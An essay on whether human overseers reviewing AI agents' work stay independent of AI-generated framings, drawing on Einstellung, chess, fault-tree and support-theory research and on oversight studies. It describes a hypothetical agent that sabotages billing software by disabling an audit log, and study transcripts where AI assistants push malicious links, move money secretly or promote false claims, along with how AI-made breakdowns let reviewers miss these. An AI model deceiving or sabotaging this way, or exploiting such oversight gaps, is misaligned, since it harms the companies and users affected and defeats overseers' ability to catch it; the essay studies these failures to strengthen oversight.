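# Can human overseers stay independent of the AI framings they routinely work with?

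## What overseers do with AI help, and what independence means

An overseer is a person who judges whether an AI system's output or behaviour is correct and safe. Overseers rate a model's answers during training, test new models before release, and review the work of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by taking many actions on their own. Overseers increasingly use other AI systems to summarise the material, split the job into parts and suggest where to look. It is an open question whether people who work this way keep their own judgement. They may come to see each problem as the AI presents it, and miss the errors they are supposed to catch.

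Suppose an AI agent spends a night adding a feature to a software company's billing program. It leaves a record of 2,000 actions, including the files it opened, the code it wrote and the tests it ran. An overseer must decide whether the record contains sabotage, meaning a step that harms the company under cover of the assigned work. Reading the record at one minute per action would take 33 hours, so a second AI splits the job into eight questions. They ask whether the feature works, the tests pass, the program runs as fast as before, the code follows the house style, the manual matches the code, old invoices still load, the company holds licences for the new software libraries, and the agent stayed within its budget. The second AI gives an answer to each question, along with the relevant lines of the record. The overseer checks that all eight answers are correct and approves the work, but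 misses that the agent switched off the log of who changes a customer's bank details at action 1,312, because none of the questions covered it.

The overseer tested each answer on its merits but accepted the list of questions as given. This case is hypothetical, but *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real breakdown into 14 subtasks, none of them about suspicious behaviour.

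### Why oversight uses AI help

"Scalable oversight" is the usual name for methods that use AI to help people judge work they could not judge well alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) prefer "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean able to handle a large number of items.

Their own experiment shows why people might need the help. People and an AI with a search engine both judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models was accurate. Individual raters, recruited online, were right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%. People were still useful for the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote of the human raters 71.3%. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, better than either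 alone.

The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* puts more weight on the shortage of human time than on the difficulty of the work. It argues that people could eventually understand almost any single action of a near-term AI, but an AI project involves so many actions that each gets only a little human time. AI help then lets overseers check better in the time they have. The billing case fits this well, since the overseer would very likely have found the missing log with a free month. The shortage of time also makes the worry about frames more pressing, because an overseer who is short of time is probably the least likely to draw up a fresh list of questions.

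By late 2026, much checking and research already involved AI. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers of monitoring, from probes on a model's internal activity to an automated investigation, followed by a human response. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

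### History: how decomposition entered oversight

Decomposition means splitting a problem into smaller questions and then combining the answers. It entered the field largely through *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), which proposed a training method called iterated amplification. When a question is too hard to answer directly, a person picks a useful subquestion and a copy of the AI answers it. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds, and then the person puts together a final answer. The AI learns to produce that final answer directly, and the improved AI helps with harder questions. To save labour, a second model learns to imitate the person's choices and generates the training data in the person's place. Factored cognition, as Xu and colleagues describe it, also divides reasoning into separate workspaces, where people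 answer small questions and an AI learns to copy and extend what they do. Recursive reward modelling, a related proposal from 2018, trains AI helpers on narrower tasks so that they can help people evaluate a system on a broader one.

Christiano and colleagues had no outside measure of a good answer in their 2018 scheme. They held that the objective was "implicit in the way that the human coordinates the copies", so the person had to stay involved. They added that a very sophisticated AI might eventually take over even the task of identifying useful subquestions. The billing case is an example of that handover. If the person's goals enter the process through the choice of subquestions, then an overseer who hands over the choice also hands over some of the goals. Christiano and colleagues did not test this. Their experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two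 points in a network, with a hand-written algorithm in the person's role. They noted that the results did not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

### Frames, and three ways to fail

A frame sets up a problem by fixing which question the overseer is trying to answer, which parts the question has, and which options and evidence count. The eight questions in the billing case are a frame. A shortlist of three possible verdicts would also be one, as would a summary that puts the test results first and the configuration changes last. Nobody can review 2,000 actions without some frame, and an AI's may well be better than one a tired person would come up with. A frame becomes a problem when the overseer can no longer consider questions, options or evidence that it leaves out.

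An overseer with AI help can miss the sabotage in three quite different ways.

- **Following a wrong answer.** Suppose the list had a ninth question, whether the agent changed any security setting, and the AI's answer was "no". The overseer accepts it. The right question was on the page, and a look at the record would have shown that the answer was false.
- **Failing to think of an alternative.** Suppose instead that the overseer sees that the log is off. A note from the AI explains that logging slowed down the tests. The explanation is plausible, and the overseer never comes up with the rival one, that the agent wanted later changes to go unseen.
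- **Never asking the right question.** This is the case as first told. Every answer was correct, and the overseer had no explanations to weigh because the log never came up.

These failures call for different evidence. To study wrong answers, a researcher can plant some and count how often people accept them. A missing alternative is harder to detect, because the researcher has to know what people would have thought of by themselves. A missing question can go undetected if the researcher scores only the parts. The overseer in the billing case, for example, would get eight out of eight. To detect this failure, the researcher has to compare the overseer's verdict on the whole record with the correct one.

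These failures also need different remedies. An instruction to double-check every answer might well stop an overseer from accepting a false "no", and it might prompt a second look at the story about slow tests. It would not help the overseer with eight correct answers, and it would take time away from reading the record. In real work the failures can occur together. An overseer who trusts the false one-line summary "routine feature work, no concerns" has a wrong answer and is also less likely to consider rival explanations or ask further questions.

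### Independence as a matter of where errors fall

Independence could mean, for example, that the overseer does not report to the team that built the AI, or that they have never seen its output. The statistical sense matters most for catching errors. An overseer is independent of an AI to the extent that the two make errors on different items. How much someone uses the AI does not settle whether they are independent in this sense, since even someone who has never used it may make errors on the same items.

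Let m_h be the share of sabotaged records that the human overseer misses, and m_a the share that the AI misses. The share that both miss is then

P(both miss) = m_h·m_a + φ·√(m_h(1−m_h)·m_a(1−m_a))

If the human's and the AI's misses were independent, the probability that both miss would be m_h·m_a. Everything after the plus sign is the covariance between "the human misses" and "the AI misses", which Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) call excess joint error in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. This covariance equals φ (phi), the correlation between the two events, multiplied by both of their standard deviations. A yes-or-no event with probability m has a standard deviation of √(m(1−m)).

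Suppose the overseer misses 30% of sabotaged records and the AI misses 10%. If φ is 0, 0.30 × 0.10, or 3%, of sabotaged records get past both. If φ is 0.4, the extra term is 0.4 × √(0.21 × 0.09), or about 0.055, so about 8.5% get past both. That is nearly three times as much sabotage, though the overseer and the AI are each as accurate as before.

If the AI misses 100 of 1,000 sabotaged records, the overseer catches 70 of those 100 when φ is 0, but only 15 when φ is 0.4. The correction rate, which is the share of the AI's wrong answers on which the human answer is right, therefore falls from 70% to 15%, while the overseer's overall miss rate stays at 30%. An organisation that tracked only the average accuracy of its overseers would not detect this fall.

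In this example, a φ of 0.4 is close to the worst possible. The overseer and the AI cannot jointly miss more records than the AI misses alone, so their joint miss rate cannot exceed 10%. It reaches that limit at a φ of about 0.51, when the overseer catches none of the AI's misses. An overseer who missed half of all sabotage, but independently of the AI, would leave only 5% undetected. That overseer would be more useful as a second check than one who missed less sabotage overall but had a φ of 0.4.

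The arithmetic assumes that an alarm from either side is enough to stop the work. If the overseer can dismiss the AI's alarm, more bad cases will get through than the formula implies. The arithmetic also leaves out false alarms, which matter a great deal because they stop work needlessly, but they do not change how many bad cases both the overseer and the AI miss.

A shared frame can raise φ fairly directly. If the AI and the overseer use the same eight questions, and those questions skip part of the record, both will miss whatever is in that part. But a high φ alone does not show that this has happened, because some items are hard for everyone.

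Suppose that a fifth of the sabotaged records are hard and the rest easy. The AI misses half of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. People who have never seen the AI's output miss 90% of the hard ones and 15% of the easy ones. Overall, the AI misses 10% and people miss 30%, as before. The AI's misses and people's misses are unrelated among the hard records and among the easy ones. Yet across all the records, both miss the same record 9% of the time, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.44. This is higher than in the example above, even though the AI has not influenced the people.

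Real data look much like this. Xu and colleagues found that many of the items their AI got wrong were hard for people too, and Shi and colleagues measured a φ of 0.41 between AI models and people who had worked without AI assistance. So an overseer's errors may overlap with an AI's for reasons that no change in working practice would remove. To show influence, a study has to compare people who have the AI's help with people who don't, on the same items, and measure both groups against the same AI answers. It also has to analyze the items where the AI is wrong separately, because help can raise accuracy where the AI is right and lower it where the AI is wrong, and the two changes may cancel in the average. Over-reliance, in the strict sense, is doing worse with the help than without it on the items where the AI is wrong.

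Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. Ideally, help is assigned at random so that the two groups differ in nothing else. Shi and colleagues could not confirm from their records that this had happened, so they treat their comparison as observational. They also found a problem with panel size. They scored each item by the most common answer among its raters, but on one set of factual questions, some older ratings had ended up in the unassisted group, giving it 7.26 answers per question against about 3.15 in the assisted groups. Larger panels tend to vote more accurately, so the unassisted group looked better only because it had more answers per question, and the apparent effect of assistance reversed. Shi and colleagues set the older ratings aside and compared panels of about three.

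## How a first idea blocks a better one

In the billing case, an overseer who accepts the AI's note about slow tests may never think of another explanation for the missing log. Psychologists have studied failures of this kind since the 1940s, mostly with arithmetic puzzles and chess problems. They call it the Einstellung effect (from a German word for an attitude or a setting) when a familiar or first solution keeps a person from finding a better one. Solving puzzles is very different from reviewing an AI agent's work, but with a puzzle, unlike in a real review, the experimenter knows that a better solution exists and can test whether the same person finds it once the first idea is removed.

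### The water jars

The American psychologist Abraham Luchins published the best-known experiment on this effect in 1942. He asked people to work out how to measure a given amount of water with three unmarked jars. Suppose jar A holds 21 units, jar B 127 and jar C 3, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. Luchins then gave them several more problems that the same rule, B − A − 2C, solves.

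He then set a problem with jars A, B and C holding 23, 49 and 3, and a target of 20. The practised rule still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but it is much quicker to fill A and pour off C (23 − 3 = 20). In another problem, the jars held 28, 76 and 3 and the target was 25. The practised rule fails here because it gives 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42, and only A − C works (28 − 3 = 25).

In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report that after a set of practice problems, over 80% of participants missed the short method when both methods worked, and 64% failed the problem that needed it. Only 5% failed in a control group that skipped the practice, so the practice made people miss the answer, not the difficulty of the sums. Other samples gave similar rates. Shulman's *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1951) cites a group of Luchins's college freshmen who used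 the long method in 77% of their solutions to the first two test problems.

Luchins thought that doing more than one practice problem made no further difference. Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested this in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* by randomly assigning 81 students to do between 0 and 40 practice problems.

| Practice problems | Used the short method on both of the next two problems, where either method works | Solved the problem that only the short method solves |
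|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

Judging from the percentages, each group had only 9 to 21 students, so the differences between adjacent rows mean little. But the overall decline is clear, and Luchins was wrong. A single practice problem was enough to stop most students from using the shorter method while the old one still worked, but their ability to find it after the old method had failed held up through ten practice problems and dropped with twenty or forty.

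The students could not have seen the problem in their ordinary results. They solved at least 95% of the practice problems correctly, and those who had more practice got faster. Students given forty problems took 18 seconds on the last one, while students given five took 41 seconds. A supervisor who tracked speed and accuracy on the familiar problems would have seen steady improvement. Forty such problems probably took less than half an hour, so we can't safely infer from this how months of work with an AI affect an overseer.

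Haste seems to make the effect worse. In one of Luchins's experiments, 98 schoolchildren were told that the test was timed and would affect their grades, and the experimenters remarked on how slow they were compared with younger children. Of these children, 97% failed to solve the problem that needed the short method, compared with 58% under calmer conditions. This experiment mixed haste with fear, but Shulman also describes a 1950 experiment in which the psychologist Milton Rokeach varied only how long people had to think before writing down a solution. Those with the least time stuck to the old method most. An overseer who has to review 2,000 actions by a deadline is in a similar position.

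### Chess players who looked and did not see

Luchins's participants had formed their habit only minutes earlier, in a task they had no particular skill at. Overseers are supposed to be good at their job, so it matters whether skilled people get stuck too. Bilalić and colleagues gave strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was smothered mate, a five-move sequence that every young player learns, in which a player sacrifices the queen so that an enemy piece blocks its own king's escape. The other took three moves but was less familiar. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win. Those who missed the three-move mate then saw the same position with one bishop moved, which prevented smothered mate but still allowed the three-move mate. A group of weaker players saw only this altered position.

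Chess ratings have a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200, so a player's rating shows how many standard deviations they are above the average rated player.

| Players | Strength (standard deviations above average) | Number of players | Found the three-move mate with smothered mate available | Found it with smothered mate removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 6 | 100% | not tested |
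| International Masters | 5 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | 8 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | 8 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | 8 | not tested | 0% |

With smothered mate on the board, Masters did about as well as Class B players did without it. Masters are about three standard deviations stronger than Class B players, and the same gap separates International Masters from Class A and Candidate Masters from Class C. A player has almost no chance in a game against someone that much stronger. The groups are small (18% is two Masters out of eleven), but a further experiment with 36 other experts and four more ordinary positions gave similar results. With the familiar move available, the International Masters and Grandmasters found the best move 92% of the time, the Masters 69% and the Candidate Masters 35%.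 With it removed, the corresponding groups of weaker players found the best move 91%, 66% and 47% of the time.

The experts did not simply stop at the first mate they saw. All of them noticed smothered mate first, and all of them then looked for something shorter. Those who failed spent a median of eight or nine seconds on this search and those who succeeded seven to ten, so the successful players did not try harder in any obvious way. (Nobody searched for long, even though there was no time limit.)

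*Why good thoughts block better ones* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) recorded chess players' eye movements. The players reported that they were looking for a better solution, but their eyes stayed on the parts of the board relevant to the solution they already had. Bilalić and McLeod's Scientific American article, *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, gives the number of players as five. When the researchers told them that the quick mate had been there all along, one insisted that it must be a different problem, saying, "I would have noticed such a simple solution."

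In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet explain this as a loop. A familiar feature of the chess position brings a known solution to mind, and the player then looks mainly at the squares relevant to that solution. What they see there fits the solution, which makes it seem more likely to be right. They pay little attention to squares that matter only for other solutions, so they find nothing that would break the loop. They still believe they are searching with an open mind.

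In the billing case, the loop would start with the note about slow tests, which sends the overseer to the test timings. The timings did improve after the agent switched off the log, which seems to confirm the note. The evidence for sabotage would be somewhere else, perhaps in what the agent did to customers' bank details after action 1,312, and an overseer checking timings has no reason to look there. This is only an extrapolation from chess, but it would explain how someone could check the note against the evidence, find that it fits, and still be wrong.

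Eye movements are an imperfect guide to thought, because a player may look back at the familiar squares to work out how a new move would affect the pieces there. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found signs of this among their most successful players and warn that the share of time spent looking at a region can overstate how stuck someone is.

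People also underestimate the effect in others. Bilalić and colleagues showed twelve experts both solutions to the smothered-mate position and asked how many players would find the shorter one. The experts guessed 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters, but the true figures were 18% and 0%. A manager who already knows about the sabotage may similarly overestimate how likely the reviewers were to catch it.

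People who have rightly rejected a solution can also overlook it when it later becomes correct. In another experiment, Bilalić and colleagues recruited twelve specialists in a particular line of play. In the first position, a standard plan worked. In the next, a bishop stood on a different square and the plan failed, as all twelve knew. In the last, the bishop was still there, but a knight had also moved and the plan worked again. Four of the five Grandmasters found it, but none of the seven other players did. Most of them mentioned the plan and dropped it, apparently because the bishop had been a good reason to reject it a few minutes earlier. An overseer who has correctly dismissed ten missing logs as harmless could similarly dismiss an eleventh that is not.

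### Why a plausible mistake is worse than an obvious one

Smothered mate is slower than the alternative but still wins the game, so it doesn't show what happens when the familiar idea is bad. Sheridan and Reingold tested this with 17 experts and 17 novices (active club players without a rating). Each player had up to three minutes per position to choose White's best move. Four of the twelve positions contained a familiar-looking attack on the king that did not lead to checkmate. The attacking move was a blunder in three of these positions, and in the fourth it was good but not the best available.

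Eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose the good but inferior move. None of the experts chose a blunder, and most of the novices avoided them too. Eye movements followed the same pattern. Players who chose the good but inferior move kept looking at that corner of the board until the end, whereas with the blunders both experts and novices gradually looked elsewhere. Interviews afterwards showed that six of the 16 players who picked the inferior move had believed it gave checkmate. The other ten thought, correctly, that it improved White's position.

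Sheridan and Reingold suggest that a player who works through a blunder sees that it loses a piece and so has a reason to search again, whereas a good move provides no such feedback. The evidence for this contrast is thin, because it rests on one position with a good familiar move and three with blunders, and those positions also differed in other ways.

In one of the positions that Bilalić and colleagues used, the familiar move lost the game by force, but this did not put players off. Only 13% of the Candidate Masters found the best move, their worst result on any of the four positions. Average players found it half the time when the familiar move was not available. The size of a mistake seems to matter less than how soon players notice it, since the blunders in Sheridan and Reingold's positions were apparently easy to see through, unlike this one.

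An overseer therefore needs to worry about frames whose faults don't show up on inspection, which will often be frames that are nearly right. If the AI's note had said that the agent switched off the log because of a public holiday, the overseer would have stopped to ask what was going on. The record supports the note's actual explanation, "Logging slowed down the tests", which may even be true, so the overseer is less likely to question it.

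The harm a frame does depends on how often people accept it and how much they lose when they do. In Sheridan and Reingold's experiment, the move that tempted half the players was a good one, so it did them little harm. Nothing guarantees this in oversight, where a frame can be almost entirely correct and still lead overseers to approve the one action they should have stopped. Its correct parts make it easy to accept. A poor frame would do more damage if overseers accepted it, but they would probably do so much less often.

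### From solving to checking

In the jar and chess experiments, the blocking idea came from people's own memory or recent practice, whereas an overseer gets it from an AI. Research on design is closer to the overseer's situation because it shows that an idea from outside, even a flawed one, can narrow what comes next. Jansson and Smith described this effect, called design fixation, in 1991. Designers who had seen an example produced designs that stayed close to it and copied its flaws.

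AI tools can apparently strengthen this kind of fixation. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 60 participants an AI image generator to help them come up with visual designs. Those participants stayed closer to an initial example than a baseline group did, and their ideas were fewer, less varied and less original. An overseer needs a correct explanation rather than a novel one, but someone who considers fewer and more similar explanations is less likely to have the correct one among them.

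This evidence leaves a large gap, because all of these people were solving a problem or designing something, and none had to decide whether someone else's answer was right. It isn't obvious whether a first idea would block checkers more or less than it blocks solvers. A checker has put no effort into the AI's explanation and may find it easier to drop. But a solver knows the task is to find the best solution, while a checker who sees a plausible explanation can reasonably feel that the job is done.

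Medicine has cases that look more like checking. Scientific American describes doctors who take over a patient along with a colleague's diagnosis, and who then miss details that contradict it. Radiologists who find one abnormality on an X-ray sometimes overlook others that they see at once when those appear alone. Bilalić and McLeod present such errors there as forms of the Einstellung effect. Their earlier paper with Gobet was more careful and left it to future work to establish whether the same mechanism is responsible, and Sheridan and Reingold call the causes of the radiologists' errors controversial. The medical cases make it more likely that checkers get stuck in the way solvers do, but they don't settle the matter, and a doctor who accepts a colleague's diagnosis may simply trust the colleague. (Trust in advice, including the pull of a number or verdict that someone sees first, is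 a separate problem.)

The experimenters chose positions in which the familiar solution was not the best one, but in ordinary work it usually is, or is close enough. An overseer who looked for rival explanations of all 2,000 actions would never finish. It is more useful to ask what would help in the few cases where the familiar explanation is wrong.

### What weakens the effect

The simplest remedy is a warning, which helps some people. Luchins had some of his participants write "Don't be blind" on their papers before they reached the test problems, and more than half of them then used the short method. But some of the children treated the sentence as just another thing to remember, and in a speed test, college students kept using the long method even though they had been told in advance to use the direct one. Luchins and his wife Edith also tried other ways to prevent the effect, including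 replacing the numbers on the page with real jars and liquid, but Shulman reports that these had little success.

The chess players had something stronger than a warning. They were asked to find the shortest win, knew that the five-move mate might not be it, and looked for a shorter one. Every Candidate Master still failed to find it. The results probably differ because a warning makes people search but doesn't show them where to look. With the jars this is enough, because anyone who looks at 23, 3 and 20 afresh will see the answer. In the chess position the better solution was hard to spot, and the players' attention kept returning to the old one. If this is right, telling overseers to stay critical will help them find alternatives that are obvious once they pause, but will do little to help them find the rest.

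Expertise helps more. In three of the four positions in the best-move experiment, some players saw the best move immediately. Among those who did not, the International Masters and Grandmasters went on to find it in 11 of 12 cases, the Masters in 13 of 24 and the Candidate Masters in 11 of 32. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the cure for inflexible experts is more expertise, and they attribute the strongest players' success to better knowledge of the less familiar patterns. The difficulty of the problem matters too. On an easier fifth position, every expert found the best move, while fewer than half of the average players did.

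People seem to get stuck when the better answer is near the limit of what they can find. How bad this is for oversight depends on why overseers need AI help. If the work is too hard for them to judge alone, they are always at that limit, like the Candidate Masters with the three-move mate. If they could understand any single action but lack the time, they may often find the right explanation easily once they stop to look for it.

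Training that is too narrow could backfire. Bilalić and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment in which the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma gave twelve chess players a position with a familiar mate and two shorter ones. Ten players missed both shorter mates. Saariluoma then had half the players practise one of the shorter mates and half practise the other. When the players saw the position again, they found the mate they had practised and overlooked the other. Overseers trained to recognise one kind of sabotage might likewise get better at spotting that kind but not others.

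All the Masters and Candidate Masters who had missed the three-move mate found it once the bishop had moved, which made the familiar smothered mate impossible. The old idea still slowed them down. Bilalić and colleagues report that these players needed 78 seconds on average, while comparable players who had never seen the original position needed 37. An overseer could try something similar by assuming that the AI's explanation is false and asking what else would account for the missing log. But the overseer would only be pretending that the explanation is ruled out, and would still know what the AI's note said. The chess experiments did not test whether pretending is enough.

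## How a ready-made breakdown hides what it leaves out

An overseer can assume that the AI's explanation is false only if the AI has offered one, and in the billing case as first told, it had not. All eight questions had correct answers and the log never came up, so the overseer would have had to notice that something was missing from the list. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how well people notice such omissions, starting with a diagram of reasons a car might not start.

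### The car that would not start

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail, with the failure at the top and its possible causes grouped in branches below. Analysts use fault trees for hazards like nuclear power, where experience is too short to give reliable accident statistics. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) point out in *Facts vs. Fears* that someone must first use judgement to decide which branches the tree should have.

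The same three psychologists tested what happens when branches are missing, in an experiment first published as *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012). They showed college students a tree of reasons a car might fail to start and asked them to estimate how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each branch. One group saw the full tree, which had six named branches (battery, starting system, ignition system, fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups each saw a pruned tree with only three named branches and "all other problems". One pruned tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and the other lacked the battery, fuel and other engine branches.

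Pruning the tree does not change why cars fail to start, so the share of the missing branches should have moved to "all other problems". Students who saw the full tree assigned 7.8% to "all other problems" and a combined 39% to starting, ignition and mischief. Students who did not see those three branches should therefore have assigned 46.8% to "all other problems", six times as much. They assigned only twice as much, and the rest of the missing branches' share went to the three branches they did see.

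Doubling "all other problems" was barely even a partial correction, because the estimates had to add up to 100%. If the students had forgotten about starting, ignition and mischief and kept everything else in proportion, "all other problems" would still have risen from 7.8% to 12.8%. Doubling takes it to 15.6%, so only about three percentage points can reflect any awareness of the gap. Full awareness would have added 34 points to the 12.8%.

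The students were even told in their instructions that the named categories probably did not cover all possibilities, and that the extra category was there for this reason. The overseer in the billing case had no such warning, and the list had no line for other possibilities.

A second study replicated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged a car less likely to fail to start. The added finding may matter more for oversight. If it carries over, a short list of things to check could make the whole record look safer, as well as drawing attention away from whatever the list omits.

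Fischhoff and colleagues also varied how finely they divided the tree. Adding detail had only small effects, but splitting one branch into two made people think it more important. Even a complete breakdown can therefore mislead by its emphasis. In the billing case, six of the eight questions are about the quality of the software and its manual. If a question about security settings had been added, it would have been one of nine, and an overseer might have given it about a ninth of the attention.

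Experience helped very little. Professional car mechanics, with an average of about 15 years in the trade, were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were. In chess, by contrast, stronger players were less likely to get stuck. One possible reason is that the chess players were searching for something better, while the mechanics were only dividing 100 failures among the branches they were shown. The mechanics surely knew that ignition systems fail, but nothing in the task prompted them to compare the tree with what they knew.

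Experts who draw up their own lists leave things out too. Slovic and colleagues noted in 1980 that engineers typically did not calculate the probability that a new dam would fail, although about one in 300 failed when its reservoir first filled.

### Why unnamed causes lose their weight

The psychologists Tversky and Koehler offered a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. "Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same event, but people tend to judge the second description more probable. The theory expresses the judged probability of hypothesis A, as against its alternative B, as

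P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s, the support for a hypothesis, is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. A lumped hypothesis usually gets less support than its parts would get if someone named them.

Suppose six causes of failure are equally common and each has a support of 1 when named. A tree names three of them and groups the rest under "other". If "other" kept its full support of 3, people would judge it 3 / (3 + 3), or 50%, likely. But if the word brings to mind only a third of what the three names would have, its support is 1 and people judge it 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%, likely. The judged probability of each named cause then rises from 17% to 25% without any new evidence about it.

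The same formula covers the split branch. Suppose a tree names all six causes but splits one of them into two halves with a support of 0.7 each. That cause's total support rises from 1 to 1.4, and its share from 17% to 22%.

In the billing case, the hypothesis "something is wrong with this work" covers many possible faults, such as failing tests, a slow program or old invoices that don't load. The eight correct answers rule out every fault the AI named. The remaining faults are grouped together as "something else is wrong", which on this theory will seem less likely than it is. The overseer would feel reassured for a reason that has little to do with the record.

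The theory probably predicts the direction of the error well, but not its exact size. *Support Theory* reports that the effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies than when they estimate probabilities. The fault-tree students were estimating frequencies, so their task did not favour a large effect. However, the theory's formula requires the judged probabilities of two rival hypotheses to add up to exactly 100%, and Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found some judgements that added up to more than 100% and others that added up to less.

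It also leaves open why "other" brings so little to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first is availability. People judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, and they think of few without a name to prompt them. The second is ambiguity. A person may think of a missing cause, such as a broken starter motor, but count it under a branch that is still there, such as the battery. The third is credibility. People may reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree included the important causes. To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible their cover story was and separately recorded which causes people could think of.

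The right remedy depends on the explanation. If credibility were the only cause, telling overseers that AI-made lists are often incomplete would be enough. Clearer labels would resolve ambiguity. But if availability is a cause, even an overseer who distrusts the list will not know what is missing.

Credibility is probably not the full explanation, because the students underrated "all other problems" even though the instructions had told them the list was incomplete. Tversky and Koehler also had people take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. Nobody could take their own phone number as a hint from the experimenter, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. This experiment shows the effect of naming a possibility, so it is only indirect evidence about pruned trees, which leave possibilities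 unnamed.

### A breakdown that lost the question

The fault-tree researchers removed branches on purpose, but in Xu and colleagues' experiment, an AI drew up the breakdown and left out the most important question without anyone intending it.

The study used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and questions from eight collections. Some questions asked for facts that people could look up, while others were about long stories or graduate-level science. Three collections contained conversations and work records in which an AI assistant may have been deceiving someone, and the question was whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. On 952 test questions, the majority vote of people without help was right 49.9% of the time, and GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time.

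The researchers then took the questions in each collection on which the AI was least confident and tried two kinds of help. In subtask delegation, GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, answered each one and rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1. A person answered the subtasks rated below 0.8 and could also override the AI's other answers. GPT-5-mini then combined everything into a final answer. On average, it produced 8.86 subtasks per question and sent 1.77 of them to a person. In top-2 assistance, the person answered the whole question after seeing GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each.

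The table shows how many of the 122 test questions each method got right. The human answers are majority votes, usually of three people.

| Type of question | Number of questions | People alone | AI alone | Top-2 assistance | Subtask delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up (FACTS Search) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Very hard specialist questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
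| Logic and language puzzles (Big-Bench) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Deception (three collections) | 17 | 9 | 14 | 13 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 47 | 36 |

Delegation worked best on factual questions. A question such as who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born splits into two lookups, each of which can be done without knowing about the other. GPT-5-mini identified many of these lookups as ones it might get wrong and sent almost half of them to people. Even so, delegation gained only two questions out of 20 over people working alone.

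The gain on long stories is larger, but it is not evidence of better human oversight, because GPT-5-mini sent people only 0.5% of the subtasks for these stories and delegation got the same number of questions right as the AI alone. On the specialist questions, delegation succeeded twice where people alone and the AI alone never did. Xu and colleagues think the subtasks gave people a place to start looking.

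On graduate-level science questions, the score fell from six out of twelve without help to one with the breakdown. Many of these questions require several pieces of specialist knowledge at once, and the one success was a chemistry problem that already came in steps. On some of the others, GPT-5-mini was at least 90% confident in every subtask, sent none to a person, and still got the final answer wrong. People's score without help may be somewhat inflated, which would exaggerate the fall. The correct option always came first in this collection, and people chose the first option 38% of the time, compared with 21% in other multiple-choice collections.

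Delegation got none of the 17 deception questions right. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, including weed removal, ground-cover plants and ways to keep cats away. In another case, an agent had secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. All 14 subtasks were about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and GPT-5-mini answered them all itself. In a third, an assistant was promoting a false claim. The subtasks did cover whether the claim was true, but the two that went to people were about sources and alternative motives, not whether the assistant was being deceptive.

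A score of zero is strange for a yes-or-no question. About a third of the transcripts in the three deception collections were honest, so a method that called everything innocent should normally get about a third right. Either the 17 questions included hardly any honest transcripts, or GPT-5-mini, which compiled the final answers from notes on weeds and spreadsheets, often gave no verdict on whether a transcript was suspicious.

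The zero isn't evidence in either case that people were fooled. They filled in subtasks and GPT-5-mini wrote the final answer, so some may have found the tutor very suspicious but had no obvious place to record it. Unlike the fault-tree experiments, in which people failed to notice a gap, this one shows that a procedure can leave out a question regardless of what the people in it think.

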